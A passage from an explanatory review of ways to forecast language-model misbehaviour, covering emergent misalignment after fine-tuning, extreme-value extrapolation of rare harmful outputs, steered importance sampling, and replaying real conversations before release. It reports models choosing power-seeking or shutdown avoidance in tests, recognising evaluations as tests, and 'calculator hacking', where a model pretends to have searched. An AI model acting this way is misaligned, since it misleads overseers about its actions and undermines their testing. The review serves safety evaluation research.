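The Lasso learned from the fine-tuned model's scores on most of the questions and predicted the rest, so it could not have made these forecasts before fine-tuning. The study also covers only two related Qwen models. A more basic doubt is that guessing the average is easy to beat. Someone who read the questions might also be able to tell which ones would get harmful answers, and comparing the Lasso's forecasts with that person's would show whether the activations add anything.

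Another of their results bears more directly on why the effects of narrow training spread. When a test question's activations overlapped more with those of the training questions before fine-tuning, fine-tuning tended to shift its activations at the last word in the same directions as theirs. Random directions showed almost no such relationship. If this holds for other models, a developer could use the overlap to choose which unfamiliar questions to test first.

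### Extrapolating rare behaviour from a small test

Emergent misalignment is common enough to show up in a few dozen questions, but a dangerous behaviour may be much rarer. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in ten million uses. The chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 tests is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.001$$

or 0.1%. In a billion uses, the expected number of occurrences is 100. Even a perfect result in 10,000 tests is compatible with a much higher rate. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures, and a billion uses would produce about 300,000.

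In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring probabilities instead of counting failures. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that the model's response to it shows the behaviour. When the behaviour is producing one specific harmful sentence, researchers can calculate this from the probability the model gives each token, so they can measure a probability of one in a million without running the model a million times.

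Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. To estimate it for large $n$, the researchers convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should grow in a straight line with $\log n$. Converting back to probabilities gives

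$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

They fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 exceeds a probability of $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$. Looking at ten times as many queries reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The law predicts that each further tenfold increase will reduce it by a third again, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The most dangerous of 10,000 queries would then succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7%.

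Jones and colleagues tested the law on requests asking Claude models how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the results for much larger sets. The table compares the fitted law with a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a normal distribution. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, fitted law | Average error, simpler method |
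|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Some very large misses account for part of this, since 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. The fitted law underestimated this probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The difference matters because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

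They also looked at misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 sets of instructions from an imagined developer. Here the law's average error was 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Its advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no set of instructions in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. The average error in those cases was 0.14 for the law and 0.18 for the simpler method.

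These experiments extrapolate by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the law to extend further but lacked the resources to check. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real users change their requests and attackers adapt theirs to the model.

### Making rare outputs more common

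Measuring an elicitation probability is harder when many different responses would count as harmful, because researchers have to sample responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that a small sample can be very misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

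They reduce the cost by steering the model's activations towards harmful responses and then correcting for the steering. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of response $x$, $q(x)$ is the steered model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ steered responses is

$$\hat P=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response with probability 0.0001 and the steered model gives it with probability 0.2. In 500 samples from the steered model, the response should appear about 100 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which equals the original model's probability. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably not have produced this response. On the benchmarks tested, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20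 times fewer samples.

This is a promising use of activation directions because the estimate does not depend on anyone understanding them. The correction makes the estimate right on average for any steering direction, provided that the steered model can still produce every response the original can. With a poor direction, the estimate is noisier and may miss kinds of harm that the steering does not encourage.

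The estimate applies to one query at a time, and harmless rewording can change the probability by several powers of ten. Angell and colleagues therefore use extreme-value theory to extend their estimates to untested queries. But these forecasts, like those of Jones and colleagues, require a definition of the harmful behaviour.

### Replaying real conversations

A more direct approach is to test a new model on what users ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it instead. A language model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases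 in the GPT-5 series.

Replaying conversations also reduces evaluation awareness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

Across three releases, the forecasts from replayed conversations were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only some of the categories. In those categories, the usual tests got the direction right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the replayed conversations.

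For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. The forecasts beat those based on the usual tests, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The forecasts did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. That assumption is hard to improve on when little changes between releases, and the simulation did better than it in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

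The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. Such a match is hard to achieve for models that use many tools, because the result of each action depends on files and websites that keep changing.

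### Advance predictions and unnamed behaviour

| Basis of the forecast | What it predicts | How far ahead | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether a named failure will become clearly more common | Before fine-tuning | AUROC 0.801 |
| Persona features | Whether a fine-tuned model is broadly misaligned | After fine-tuning, but with less bad data than behavioural tests need | Perfect separation in the main experiments |
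| Earlier activations | How harmless the answer to each question will be | Activations from before fine-tuning, but fitted to scores from after it | 22–52% of variation explained |
| Highest probabilities in a small test | The most dangerous query in a much larger set | Up to 1,000 times as many queries | 72% within a factor of ten |
| Replayed conversations | How often 20 named failures will occur in use | The next release | Mostly within a factor of two to five, worst case 21 |

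Only the GPT-5.4 study came close to a true advance prediction. Its researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use, but after the release and with an updated method. The forecasts from training data and from small tests are somewhat weaker evidence. The researchers checked them against results that they had not used for fitting, but they had already collected those results or could produce them at will. The researchers who studied persona features chose the features after seeing which models were misaligned.

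Most of these methods would miss a behaviour that nobody had named. The forecaster that reads training data needs a failure mode with a past record, a persona vector needs a description, and extrapolation needs a rule for deciding whether a response counts as the behaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest using $B$, the dataset's strongest push towards any failure, to warn of unknown ones. They propose testing this by withholding some failure modes from the forecaster during training, but have not yet done so.

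Replaying conversations offers a better chance of finding a new behaviour, because an auditor can search the replies for anything strange. Calculator hacking was new when it appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. But they ran the audit after release, and they give no other example. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, whereas a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and the auditor would still have to notice it.

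The conversations also come from users of an earlier model. If a new model can do things its predecessor could not, people will use it in situations that the old conversations don't cover. Williams and colleagues accept that their method could miss the resulting dangers, however many conversations they replay.
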